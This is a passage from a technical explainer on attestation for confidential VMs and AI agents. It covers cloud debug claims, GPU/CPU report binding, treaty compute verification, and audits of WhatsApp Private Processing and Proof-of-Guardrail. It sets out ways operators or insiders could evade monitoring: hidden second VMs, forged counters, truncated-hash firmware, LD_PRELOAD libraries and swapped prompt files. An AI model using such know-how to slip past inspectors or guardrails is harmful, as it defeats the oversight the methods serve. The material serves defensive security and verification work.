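Azure's tokens follow AMD's fields closely. Microsoft's *Claim sets* lists "x-ms-sevsnpvm-is-debuggable" and "x-ms-sevsnpvm-migration-allowed", which are bits 19 and 18 of the guest policy expressed as true or false. Other claims contain the launch measurement, the host data, the report data and the version numbers. The family, image and guest-version claims describe the "Host Compatibility Layer", a layer of Microsoft's own software inside the guest, not the customer's application.

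In Azure's design, the software in the enclave creates its keys, writes the public ones into a block of text, and puts a hash of that text in the report as report data. According to Microsoft, the attestation service hashes the text again, checks that the result matches, and copies the keys into the token. A relying party can then use one of those keys to encrypt a secret for the enclave. In Microsoft's sample token, the report data is a 32-byte hash followed by 32 zero bytes.

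Azure issues tokens according to a policy that the customer writes, so a token alone doesn't show that debugging is off. Microsoft's example policy for Intel SGX permits an enclave only if debugging is off and the right author signed the code, so a debuggable enclave gets no token. Without that rule, a debuggable enclave can get a valid token in which the debug claim is "true". Each token includes a hash of the policy, but many relying parties would find it simpler to read the debug claim.

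Google's tokens contain a debug claim called "dbgstat", but it means different things in different products. Confidential Space is Google's hardened environment for running a customer's packaged program (a "container") in a confidential virtual machine. For this product, Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* defines dbgstat as the debug status of the operating-system image, which is "disabled-since-boot" for production images and "enabled" for debug images. A debug image is a development version that gives access to the person who runs the workload, whereas the hardware's debug bit gives access to the host.

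For ordinary confidential virtual machines, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM token claims* defines dbgstat as the debug status of the hardware and lists it as unavailable for AMD SEV, the older relative of SEV-SNP. However, the page's readable example is an AMD SEV token with dbgstat set to "disabled-since-boot", and in the encoded AMD SEV example just above it, dbgstat decodes to "enabled". The encoded token also has Secure Boot off, although the page describes that claim as always true. These documentation samples don't show what live tokens contain, but a developer who copied the readable one into a policy would be checking a claim that Google describes as unavailable.

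The security firm NCC Group (2025) found a related pitfall when it reviewed Confidential Space for Google. A customer can let a workload use AWS resources if its token meets certain conditions. If the customer forgets to require "STABLE" in the image's support status claim, a workload on a debug image could use those resources too. Checking the operating system's name would not prevent this, because production and debug images both have the value "CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE". NCC Group thought that readers of Google's documentation might not realize how important the "STABLE" check is.

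Confidential Space tokens also contain a claim, "monitoring_enabled", with a memory value of either true or false. "False" rules out one known route by which information leaves the environment. "True" is harder to interpret, because the claim doesn't specify what data the monitoring collects or who receives it. Neither value covers logs the application itself sends out.

The more basic "hwmodel" claim names the type of hardware. Its possible values include Intel TDX, two older AMD technologies, and "GCP_SHIELDED_VM". A Shielded VM has a verified boot but does not encrypt its memory against the host. A relying party could therefore see a valid Google signature, Secure Boot on and debugging off from a machine that was never sealed from Google.

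A debugger may also run inside the guest. For Azure machines, Kostal and colleagues define separate claims for debugging the kernel, the boot process and the hypervisor. A kernel debugger could let the customer's own staff see inside a guest while the hardware's debug bit remained 0, so no single debug claim is enough to establish who can see inside.

### The GPU's confidential mode

A GPU has its own debug settings. In Confidential Space, the token lists an NVIDIA GPU's mode as "OFF", "ON" or "DEVTOOLS". Google Cloud defines "ON" as the state in which the H100's hardware, firmware and software have fully activated the confidential features. "DEVTOOLS" is for developers, who can use it to find faults before they switch to "ON". Programs go through the same steps in both modes, but "DEVTOOLS" disables the protection, and the user of an AI service would notice no difference.

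Google Cloud warns that the mode claim attests only to the GPU's driver, not the entire device. The driver is software in the virtual machine, so if the machine's measurement is unknown, the driver may be a modified version that reports the wrong mode.

NVIDIA's token has no claim for the mode. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists whether the GPU's debug facilities are on, whether Secure Boot is on, whether the nonce matches, and whether the measurements match NVIDIA's reference values. It also lists the driver version and a device identifier. The definition of the debug claim doesn't mention the developer setting, so a relying party shouldn't assume that "disabled" means that setting is off.

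### The claims side by side

| Claim | What it says | Who set it | Who can see inside | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEV-SNP debug bit | Whether debug commands work | Guest's owner, at launch | If on, the host; if off, the host can't use these commands | Logins and logs inside the guest; physical attacks |
| SEV-SNP migration bit and agent identifier | Whether an agent may move the guest, and which one | Guest's owner and host, at launch | Possibly the agent | Where the agent sends the guest |
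| SEV-SNP launch measurement | Hash of the initial memory | AMD firmware | Nothing, unless the verifier knows the software | Whatever loads later |
| SEV-SNP host data | Any 32 bytes | Host | Nothing by itself | Whether the value is true |
| SEV-SNP report data | Usually a hash of a nonce and a key | Software in the guest | Nothing; it ties the report to a connection | Whether the agent runs behind that key |
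| SEV-SNP firmware versions | Age of the security software | AMD firmware; the host can choose an older reported version | An attacker, if the version has a serious flaw | Flaws that nobody has published |
| SEV-SNP chip identifier | Which chip | AMD firmware; may be blank | Nothing | Who owns the chip and where it is |
| TDX debug attribute | Whether the machine runs in debug mode | Whoever created the machine | If on, the host | Debuggers inside the guest |
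| TDX MRTD | Hash of the initial contents | TDX module | Nothing, unless the verifier knows the software | Whatever loads later |
| TDX RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Hashes added while the machine runs | Software in the guest | Nothing by themselves | Whether that software recorded honestly |
| TDX MRCONFIGID | A label for the configuration | Software, when it creates the machine | Nothing by itself | Whether the label fits |
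| Nitro PCRs | Image, role, parent and signer; all zeros in debug mode | AWS's hypervisor | If not zeros, debug mode is off | Whether AWS can see inside |
| Azure "is-debuggable" | The SEV-SNP debug bit as true or false | Azure's service, from AMD's report | If true, the host | Whether Azure checked honestly |
| Confidential Space "dbgstat" | Production or debug image | Google's service | If "enabled", whoever runs the workload | The hardware's debug setting |
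| Confidential Space "monitoring_enabled" | Whether memory monitoring is on | Google's service | If true, perhaps whoever receives the data | What the monitoring collects |
| GPU mode | Protection off, on, or in developer mode | GPU driver, through Google's service | Unless it is "ON", possibly the host | The rest of the device |

### Why a GPU report must be bound to the CPU report

A host can combine two genuine reports to give a relying party a false picture of the hardware a workload uses. Suppose the host gives a confidential virtual machine a GPU with its protection off, and keeps a protected GPU in another server. The relying party sends a nonce and asks for evidence about both the CPU and the GPU. The host forwards the virtual machine's genuine report, then passes the same nonce to the protected GPU and forwards that GPU's report too.

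Both signatures are valid, both nonces match, and both sets of measurements are good. But the model's weights and the user's prompts are on the unprotected GPU, where the host can read them. The shared nonce shows that both reports are recent, but not that the two processors are connected to each other.

The software in the enclave can close this gap, because it is the party that actually uses the GPU. One way to do it goes like this:

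1. The enclave's software opens an encrypted session with its GPU and asks for a report that contains the relying party's nonce.
2. It checks that the GPU that signed the report is the one at the other end of the session.
3. It hashes the GPU's report together with the nonce and its own public key, and puts the result in the report data of the CPU's report.
4. The verifier checks both reports, recomputes the hash and compares.

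If the host swaps in a report from another GPU, the hash no longer matches. If it swaps the GPU itself, the check in step 2 fails.

All of this depends on the verifier first recognising the virtual machine's measurement, which identifies the software on the CPU side. The hardware signs whatever hash the software gives it, so a dishonest program could skip step 2 and hash a report fetched from a remote GPU. The unidentified SEV-SNP machine in the earlier example could therefore prove nothing about its GPU, even if the GPU's report looked valid.

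In a draft, Kostal and colleagues propose that verifiers give relying parties a single token that combines the results for the processor, the guest and the GPUs. The token can include a claim, marked "true", "false" or "unknown", about whether the parts are "provably bound to each other". Their basic rule is that a relying party should release a secret only if every part passes and all the parts are bound. Since the claim is optional, a cautious relying party would treat its absence as "unknown" and hold back the secret.

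The draft also assumes that the set of processors stays fixed. If someone adds a GPU after attestation, the token still describes the old arrangement, so Kostal and colleagues require the system to block such changes. They also assume that GPUs don't exchange confidential data directly over fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. The draft's guarantees therefore wouldn't cover a large model that is split across several GPUs and relies on those links.

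## What missing attestation does and does not show

An online service can check an attestation report only if it receives one. If an agent sends no report, the service cannot tell from that alone whether the agent is hiding in a sealed environment or running on a machine with no enclave.

### Why silence doesn't reveal an enclave

The argument has four steps:

1. A valid report shows that some enclave exists.
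2. Software in an enclave can decline to present a report. On AMD hardware the host can request one on the guest's behalf, but a host that wants to keep the enclave quiet can decline too.
3. Many ordinary machines, including most home computers, have no hardware that could sign such a report.
4. So a silent agent may be in an enclave or on a machine that has none, and the service can't tell which from the silence.

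In a hypothetical example, 1,000 agents contact a service in a day. Of these, 250 attest to an enclave setup the service approves, 730 run on machines without enclave hardware, and 20 run in enclaves but don't attest. The service receives attestation reports from 250 agents and none from the other 750. Only 20 of those 750, or about 2.7%, run in enclaves.

Silence is actually evidence against an enclave here. Altogether 270 of the 1,000 agents run in enclaves, so before the service looks for a report, the chance that a given agent is in one is 27%. If the agent turns out to be silent, the chance falls to 2.7%. Other numbers would change the size of the drop but could never turn it into a rise, because every agent outside an enclave is silent and only some of the agents inside one are. (The example assumes that nobody borrows a report from another machine.)

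A service that blocked all 750 silent agents to keep out the 20 would also turn away 730 others. Asking for positive proof of an acceptable environment works better. The service then knows that 250 agents meet its standard and that it can't verify the rest, and it can decide separately what silent agents may do.

A service that objects to sealed environments also can't take a missing enclave report as evidence that someone can inspect the agent. It would need positive evidence, such as a TPM record that the machine started known software with inspection built in.

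A missing attestation is more informative when the party has promised to attest and has the hardware to do it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that treaty inspectors could presume a country is breaking the rules if it refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The treaty could also make refusal a violation. If all 1,000 agents in the example had suitable hardware and a contract that required them to attest, only the 20 would fail to do so, and they would be easy to identify. But a public website has no such contract with its visitors.

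### What the cloud operator knows

The company that runs the server knows much more than the website does. Its hypervisor starts every confidential virtual machine there, so the company knows that the machine exists even if the software inside never attests. The company can record the customer's account, the server, the start time, the amount of memory and any GPUs it assigned. It can also know the initial code, although that is typically just firmware.

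After launch, memory encryption hides a virtual machine's contents from the cloud operator. If the 20 quiet agents in the example all ran on one cloud, its launch records would include all 20, perhaps among thousands of databases and payroll systems in the same kind of virtual machine. The operator could count these machines without knowing which ones held agents. An assigned GPU would be a clue, but an agent that calls a model over the internet doesn't need one.

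Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require cloud companies to report violations on their machines, and that inspectors could treat a failure to report as a sign of complicity. This seems fair for a rule about whether enclaves exist, since the company starts them itself, but much less fair for a rule about what runs inside them.

A customer who rents a whole physical server, an arrangement known as "bare metal", can install a hypervisor and start the virtual machines. The customer then controls the host's software, and any launch records belong to the customer. The cloud company knows which processor the server has, who pays for it, and roughly how much electricity and network traffic it uses, but may not know whether it holds any enclaves, or how many. Someone who buys a server and keeps it in a basement leaves no launch record with any cloud company.

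### The second virtual machine

Even when an operator's machines do attest, each report covers only the machine that sent it. Gloria Z describes a data centre whose owner declares that it runs only certain approved models. An inspector checks the report from a confidential virtual machine there and finds nothing wrong. But the hypervisor could start a second confidential virtual machine on the same host, with a different model or without the monitoring. The hardware isolates the two machines from each other, so the approved software can't check for the second one. Nothing forces the second machine to attest, and the owner wouldn't mention it.

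This is the problem of completeness: the inspector needs to know that the declared workloads are all the workloads. Gloria Z works out how little a cheater would have to hide. Suppose the data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 operations a second, and 1% of the capacity goes undeclared:

- All the GPUs together do 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^19 operations a second.
- The undeclared 1% does 10^17 operations a second.
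- At that rate, 10^24 operations take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

The post rounds this to "about 100 days". The figure of 10^24 is the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

Gloria Z calls the calculation very rough, and its estimate of the time needed is probably too short, because it assumes that the hidden GPUs run at full speed. Baker and colleagues say that training runs commonly achieve around 50% of a chip's theoretical maximum. At 50%, the hidden run would still take less than a year, about 231 days, on the equivalent of just 100 GPUs.

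Agents are even easier to hide than training runs, because running a model takes far less computing than training one. Baker and colleagues aim their methods at projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so even if all of them worked, agents running on a few dozen GPUs could escape notice.

### Adding up the computing

The usual answer to the completeness problem is compute accounting. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes it, the operator adds up the declared computing that inspectors have verified, then compares the total with what the chips could have done. If the difference is too small to allow a violation, the operator is considered compliant.

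Declared and actual operations can differ for innocent reasons. During training, chips often recompute intermediate results to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest operator could use the same explanation to hide other work totaling 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the threshold in Gloria Z's example.

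Baker and colleagues try to get around this by counting chip-hours, which cloud companies already use for billing:

**chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into the declared work. It ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the workload, hardware and programming, so the inspector has to estimate what an efficient operator would have achieved.

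The share of GPU time left unexplained depends heavily on the utilisation the inspector assumes. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 GPUs of the same speed run for 30 days, or 7.2 million GPU-hours, and the operator declares a training run of 10^25 operations. If the inspector assumes 40% utilisation, the run accounts for about 6.9 million GPU-hours and leaves 4% unexplained. At 45%, it accounts for about 6.2 million and leaves 14% unexplained. This small change in assumed utilisation shifts the unexplained share by ten percentage points, when 1% might be enough for a violation.

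Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chips suit a treaty that can tolerate a small undeclared share. Inspectors who want a tighter limit have to combine accounting with other evidence, and each kind of evidence reduces privacy in its own way.

### Counters and certificates on the chip

Gloria Z suggests that inspectors could estimate AI activity from processors' performance counters, which tally low-level events such as completed instructions. But an operator who is hiding a second virtual machine has privileged control of the host, and could tamper with the counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even NVIDIA's H100 has no built-in sealed log.

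Detailed counters would also be bad for privacy. In the CounterSEVeillance attacks, which Gloria Z cites, an attacker uses performance counters to infer secrets inside a confidential virtual machine. This works because the values a program handles affect which operations the processor carries out. Hourly totals would presumably leak less, but they'd also make a small hidden workload easier to explain away.

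Baker and colleagues have a more ambitious idea, in which AI chips sign a certificate for every workload. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, and that software could prevent the operator from deleting a certificate or failing to make one. Step 2 of the asymmetry argument would then no longer hold for such a chip.

Certificates don't have to reveal much. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes security processors that turn detailed receipts into more abstract claims on the device itself, so the inspector sees only those claims. The paper leaves open how to stop an operator from hiding extra computation, for instance in inputs presented as training data.

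Today's chips probably aren't secure enough for this. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Designers often can't fix hardware flaws after the chips are made, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Power meters and network taps

Inspectors could avoid trusting the chips by measuring them from outside. A chip that does more work generally draws more power, and training and running a model produce different patterns. But the same reading can fit several workloads. Baker and colleagues imagine two servers whose power readings fit these possibilities:

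- The first server did either 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B.
- The second did either 200 operations of workload A or 100 of workload B.

Suppose an operator declares that one machine did 100 units of workload A and another did 100 units of workload B. In fact, the first did 200 units of B and the second did 200 units of A. The operator can produce all the declared results and has hidden another 100 units of each workload. Inspectors could respond by rejecting declarations that assign workloads to machines in ways that waste this much capacity.

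Coarse power metering reveals little private information. A meter on a server rack shows when customers are busy and perhaps what kind of work they are doing, but it is unlikely to reveal what anyone typed. Keeping error margins small might require a sensor for every chip, and Gloria Z is unsure how much such detailed readings would reveal. The sensors could also contain hidden spying equipment, so Baker and colleagues would let the data centre's owner inspect a random sample and have inspectors read the logs on site.

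Network taps collect much more. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, proposes taps that copy the traffic in and out of a group of AI servers but send the inspector only hashes of it. The operator keeps the original data and must produce the part that matches any hash the inspector challenges. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) requires the tap to cover every link between the data centre and the outside world, since the operator could otherwise move undeclared work out through a hidden channel.

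This design threatens privacy because of what the operator must store. An AI company that might otherwise delete users' prompts after a day would have to keep them for as long as the agreement required.

Confidential virtual machines make the problem worse, because the operator has only encrypted traffic to store. Baker and colleagues note that tapping the data exchanged between AI chips is useful only if the data is unencrypted or someone shares the key. The same would apply to an inspector who wanted to read traffic from an enclave. The customer would have to keep a readable copy or share the key, and probably chose an enclave to avoid sharing it.

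### Rerunning a random sample

With recomputation, an inspector reruns randomly chosen declared workloads to check whether they produce the declared results. If 1% of the declarations were false and rerunning a false one always exposed it, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

However, an inspector can't pick a workload that nobody declared. If the second virtual machine never appears in the log, even rerunning every workload in the log won't reveal it. Recomputation helps by making the declared total reliable enough to subtract in compute accounting.

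An operator could hide computing it used for other work by claiming to have run the same job more often than it did, or by declaring code with unneeded calculations that it never performed. Honest operators could also come under suspicion, because the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware. Baker and colleagues think operators can control this variation with little overhead when a model is only answering prompts.

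Recomputation probably sacrifices the most privacy, because the checking equipment has to process the actual prompts and model weights. Gloria Z suggests doing this in a second confidential virtual machine. Cankaya proposes using at least three small clusters inside the operator's building, cut off from outside networks, so that rival countries don't have to trust the same chips. The operator, the inspector and a third party would each trust one cluster. Nothing would leave unless all three agreed, and by default the output would be little more than the hashes the inspector had challenged.

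This would keep the prompts away from human inspectors but wouldn't stop every leak. A malicious machine could give a wrong answer on purpose, and the resulting disagreement would leak one bit to the inspector. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

### Memory challenges

A memory challenge tests whether a GPU has room for something undeclared. Monfared and colleagues put a 60-gigabyte block of random data into an H100's memory. At random moments, they asked for a hash that the GPU could compute quickly only if the block was still there. When the block was in the server's main memory instead, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. They then ran a 72-billion-parameter language model on the same GPU. The model and the block didn't both fit, so part of the block spilled into main memory, and they could detect the spill from the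 delay.

Smaller models caused less delay, and one that fit in memory beside the block might well go undetected. Many agents could use such a model. Monfared and colleagues also don't report how often the test would miss a violation or raise a false alarm. The test would burden honest customers too, because the block takes up most of an H100's memory, which is typically 80 gigabytes.

Cankaya describes a more thorough version in which the inspector fills all of a machine's memory with random noise and asks for pieces of it. If the right answers arrive fast enough, there was no room for a hidden program. Filling the fast memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours. To Cankaya's knowledge, though, nobody has shown that a timing test over the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's, so an operator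 might be able to cheat by using a neighbouring server's memory.

A noise test seems to intrude little on privacy, because the inspector gets back only the noise and learns nothing about what was there before. But the test would erase the contents of any enclave on the machine, so customers would have to save their work elsewhere first. Checking whether a GPU holds a particular model is more intrusive, because the checking equipment needs a way to determine the right answers and may need a copy of the weights.

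One reader of Gloria Z's post objected to the whole project, arguing that governments that obtain "privacy-preserving" monitoring will soon turn it into ordinary monitoring. The reader believes this is already happening with systems meant to protect children online. The objection is strongest against network taps and recomputation, because both require someone to store prompts that a later government could demand to read. Power meters on server racks don't store prompts, but they are much less likely to reveal a hundred hidden GPUs.

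## What attestation proves about the software inside

A service that recognises the measurement in a valid report knows which software the enclave started with, but it may want to know more. Suppose the report comes from a shopping agent whose developer promises that it never spends more than $100 without asking its owner. It's easy to run three claims together here:

- The enclave loaded this code. The hardware hashed the initial memory and signed the result, so a matching measurement is strong evidence.
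- The code has a certain property, in this case the $100 limit. The hardware can't check that. Someone has to read or test the code, then connect what they found with the hash.
- The agent took a certain action, such as ordering a coat for $90 on Tuesday. The hardware doesn't monitor purchases. It can sign a record of the order, but software has to write that record.

### From a hash to a property

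By itself, a launch measurement only lets a verifier tell whether two enclaves started with the same software. To check a property such as the $100 limit, a verifier also needs published source code, a build that others can repeat, a competent review, and some assurance that everyone is looking at the same image.

Programmers write source code, but computers usually run a compiled version that is much harder to read, and the hardware measures that version. An outsider who has read the source must compile it and check that the hash matches the hardware's measurement. Often it doesn't, because build tools insert details such as the current time and fetch the newest library versions. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who starts from the same source gets the same bytes. Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in enclaves, describes such a build in its documentation, *Backend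 infrastructure*. The company fixes the version of every input to its virtual machine image, and anyone can rebuild the image byte for byte.

A repeatable build can still include ready-made programs that it doesn't compile from source. Images for AWS's Nitro Enclaves contain such programs, including the first one that runs at startup. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a guide from the security firm Trail of Bits, advises developers to check the code behind them. Someone who rebuilt an image with the same ready-made programs would get the right hash even if one of them had a backdoor.

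Reproducible builds don't replace source code review either. If the published source lets the shopping agent spend $1,000, every rebuild will too, and its hash will still match.

A developer could also give reviewers a clean image and run a different one for selected users. A transparency log can help expose this. It is a public list that the developer can add entries to but that nobody should be able to remove entries from. A user's app can refuse to connect to any enclave whose measurement isn't in the log. The developer could still run a malicious image, but would have to add its measurement to the log, where reviewers can notice it and ask to see the image.

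### The audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. Some AI features, such as summaries of unread messages, need more computing power than a phone has, so Meta built Private Processing. The phone checks the enclave's attestation report and only then sends the messages to SEV-SNP machines with NVIDIA GPUs.

In February 2025, before the launch of WhatsApp's Private Processing, six consultants from Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks reviewing the system with full access to its source code. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Meta fully resolved 16, partly resolved four, and left eight unresolved, none of which the consultants rated above low severity. A second firm, NCC Group (2025), audited the system separately.

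The Trail of Bits consultants found no sign that Meta could see users' data during processing or kept it afterwards. But they found many ways a correct measurement could give false reassurance.

One of the hardest problems was the link between source code and image. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the images, and Meta itself had no reliable record of what went into them. Someone had compiled the firmware that starts the virtual machine by hand, and the deployment system fetched the result from internal storage. Hess and colleagues describe how a dishonest engineer could have used this:

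1. The engineer replaces the firmware with a version that compares only the first 4 bytes of the startup files' hashes, instead of all 32.
2. The change goes out with a legitimate update. Meta approves the new measurement and publishes it in the log.
3. The engineer generates variants of a malicious startup file until the first 4 bytes of the hash match those of the genuine file. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, so an ordinary computer can find a match. With 32 bytes the search would be hopeless.
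4. The malicious file gives the engineer administrator access inside an enclave with an approved measurement and a real log entry.

Hess and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that anyone, even Meta's other security engineers, would discover such a change. Meta has since automated its builds and started recording where each binary comes from, which makes it much harder for an engineer to make such a change alone. The consultants consider the issue only partly resolved, because outsiders still couldn't rebuild the full image.

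The log, which the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare keeps for Meta, had problems too. Phones didn't check which of Meta's logs a proof came from, so they would have accepted an image from a test log that nobody monitored. They also accepted proofs of any age, so a dishonest engineer could have brought back an old image with a known flaw. Meta fixed both problems. According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, since updated), base images now expire after weeks and models after months. Meta also publishes a list of revoked images every three hours.

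Users still depend on Cloudflare's honesty. Cloudflare signs each entry separately, so it could show two researchers different hashes for entry 500. They would notice only by comparing their copies entry by entry. Hess and colleagues suggest hashing each new entry together with the previous one, much as a TPM register does. If two researchers' latest values matched, they would then know that their whole histories matched. Meta replied that an attack would already require two companies to work together, and its white paper still describes the log as a simple list.

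### Inputs that the measurement missed

WhatsApp's virtual machines read settings from a disk that the host supplied, and no measurement covered that disk. The settings included environment variables, named values that a program reads when it starts. One variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load a chosen library into a program before any other library.

An insider could have added an LD_PRELOAD line to the settings and put a malicious library named evil.json on the same disk. The startup script copied every .json file in one folder, so it would have copied the library into the virtual machine. A service would then have loaded the library with full administrator rights. The library could have replaced the main program with one that sent users' messages out through the logs, and the phone would have received a valid attestation report throughout.

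The hypervisor also supplies ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system. These tables can contain small programs that the kernel runs during startup. The consultants wrote a table for an invented device, which left the launch measurement unchanged but made the guest's kernel write the hexadecimal value DEADBEEF to a memory address they had chosen. Memory encryption did not prevent this, because the guest itself did the writing.

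Meta now rejects dangerous environment variables and uses a bootloader that checks the ACPI tables, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The firm advises developers to measure every input or treat it as hostile.

Other checks had no effect or didn't exist:

- Software in the enclave compared later-loaded files with the log. When the consultants altered a file, this software printed an error and the main service started anyway.
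- The machines turned on the GPU's confidential mode but didn't check the GPU's own report. A fake device could have posed as the GPU and copied the data.
- Phones trusted the firmware version stated in the report. Old, compromised firmware could have lied about this, although it couldn't have changed the version in AMD's certificate.
- Reports contained no nonce. An attacker who stole an enclave's connection keys once could have gone on impersonating it from any server.

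Meta fixed all four. Trail of Bits thinks negative testing, which feeds a system bad inputs to see whether it stops, would have caught many of the issues.

### Prompts, weights and memory

An agent's prompt can matter as much as its code. If someone changes a shopping agent's prompt, the same program may buy different things. Model weights matter too, but they typically load from disk after startup, so the processor doesn't measure them.

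In WhatsApp's system, software in the enclave hashes the weights and prompts and looks for the hashes in the log. At the time of the audit, it hashed the contents of the files in alphabetical order of their names, but left out the names. Hess and colleagues give an example with two folders:

- In the genuine folder, "summarize_long_conversations.json" contains the long prompt and "summarize_short_conversations.json" contains the short one.
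- In the altered folder, "ignored.json" contains the long prompt and "summarize_long_conversations.json" contains the short one.

The original and altered folders contain the same two texts in the same order, so they have the same hash. But with the altered folder, the system uses the short prompt for long conversations. The audit's summary lists this issue as resolved, but its detailed finding lists it as unresolved. Meta answered that these files can't contain code that runs in the enclave. This addresses the consultants' main worry, a malicious file that takes over the machine, but a swapped prompt could change a model's behaviour without any code.

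Meta also keeps the weights and prompts private. Outside researchers can see the hashes of both in the log, but they can't read a prompt or judge how it makes the model behave.

The launch measurement never changes, so it also can't reveal an attacker who exploits a bug an hour after launch. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, a draft from a US research non-profit and its partners, describes continuous attestation of running software as "largely undefined".

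According to Meta's white paper, the WhatsApp application now loads in a container after launch. Software in the enclave checks the container's hash against the log and adds the proof to every report. Hess and colleagues, who reviewed an early plan for this, warned that an application that broke out of its container could produce reports with false container measurements. Anyone who relies on such a report therefore has to trust the container's isolation as well as the chip's.

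An agent that keeps its memory on a disk has another weakness. Tinfoil offers encrypted storage that lasts between restarts, but the measurement doesn't cover what is stored there, and the encryption doesn't stop someone from restoring an older copy of the disk. A host that can't read an agent's memory could therefore still erase the past week of it.

Some of an agent's work may also leave the enclave. When WhatsApp's assistant searches the web, it sends the search terms in readable form to Meta's servers, which forward them to a search company. Meta doesn't link the queries to the user's identity, and users can read them or turn searching off. But Meta allows five queries of up to 100 characters for each prompt, so the model can send out up to 500 characters based on a private conversation. TEE_HEE's enclave sent out much more, because an outside service that its measurement didn't cover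 answered every model query.

### A measured configuration file

Tinfoil deals with many of these gaps by bringing the settings under the launch measurement. Each customer's enclave has a file called tinfoil-config.yml, which, according to Tinfoil's *Configuration reference*, declares the containers, resources, models and routing. The file takes effect like this:

1. The developer puts the file in a public code repository. It includes a hash that commits to the model's weights.
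2. An automated process puts the hash of the file in the kernel's command line, which is a line of settings that the kernel reads at startup. It then calculates the measurement that the enclave should have, and publishes it in a public log called Sigstore.
3. When the enclave starts, the hardware's measurement covers the command line. Software in the enclave hashes the configuration file on the disk and compares the result with the hash in the command line.
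4. The enclave loads the weights. A part of the Linux kernel checks every block that it reads from the disk against the hash in the configuration file.
5. The user's software compares the enclave's measurement with the one in the log, and sends data only if they match.

If the shopping agent's developer set the $100 limit in this file, raising the limit to $1,000 would change the file's hash, which would change the command line and therefore the measurement. The user's software would then reject the enclave unless the developer had published the new version in the log.

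The file doesn't cover text that reaches the model later, such as a user's messages or a web page. It also doesn't establish what the listed software does. For example, Tinfoil promises that its billing records contain token counts, the model's name and the customer's access key, but no prompts or answers. The code is public and the measurement covers it, so anyone can check this claim, but someone has to actually do so. These details come from Tinfoil's own description of its system.

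### Proof-of-Guardrail

Developers of AI agents often want to keep their prompts and settings secret, so outsiders can't review the whole agent. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) propose measuring only the guardrail, the part that matters for safety. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's inputs, answers or tool calls and blocks those that break a rule. They put a public guardrail around a private agent and let users verify that the guardrail ran.

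The developer starts an enclave that contains a public "wrapper" program with the guardrail built in. The hardware measures the wrapper before the wrapper loads the private agent. All the agent's inputs, tool calls and answers pass through the wrapper. After each answer, the wrapper hashes the question and answer together and requests a report that contains the hash. A user can then check the report's signature, compare its measurement with that of the public code, and recompute the hash.

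Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat on platforms such as Telegram. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and ran in an AWS Nitro enclave, so users have to trust AWS to measure the code correctly. One guardrail, Llama Guard 3, classifies content as safe or unsafe. Another, Loki, checks factual claims by searching the web.

To test the system, they tampered with it in three ways:

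- They changed a line of the guardrail's code. The measurement no longer matched in any of 10 attempts.
- They changed a random byte of the report. The signature was invalid in all 100 attempts.
- They changed the agent's answer. The hash no longer matched in any of 100 attempts.

These tests show that the checks work as designed. They did not cover fooling the guardrail or bypassing it from inside the enclave, which a dishonest developer would be more likely to try.

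The enclave made everything slower:

| Task | Without enclave | In enclave | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Answer, safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Answer, fact-check test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

The times varied a lot from one run to the next, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. Producing a report added about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5. Few chatbot users would mind these delays, except perhaps the extra four seconds for a fact check.

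The enclave ran on a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small machine that could run the agent without an enclave. Over a 30-day month, that comes to about $138 instead of $7.50. Jin and colleagues explain that the enclave needs the larger machine because its whole software stack has to fit in memory. For an agent that already needed a large machine, the extra cost could be much lower.

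Jin and colleagues insist that this is not proof of safety. One reason is that guardrails make mistakes. On unsafe content, Llama Guard had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.54. With 100 unsafe examples, it would catch 54 and miss 46, and it would also flag about 38 harmless ones. The F1 score combines the two figures:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 ÷ 1.13 ≈ 0.56**

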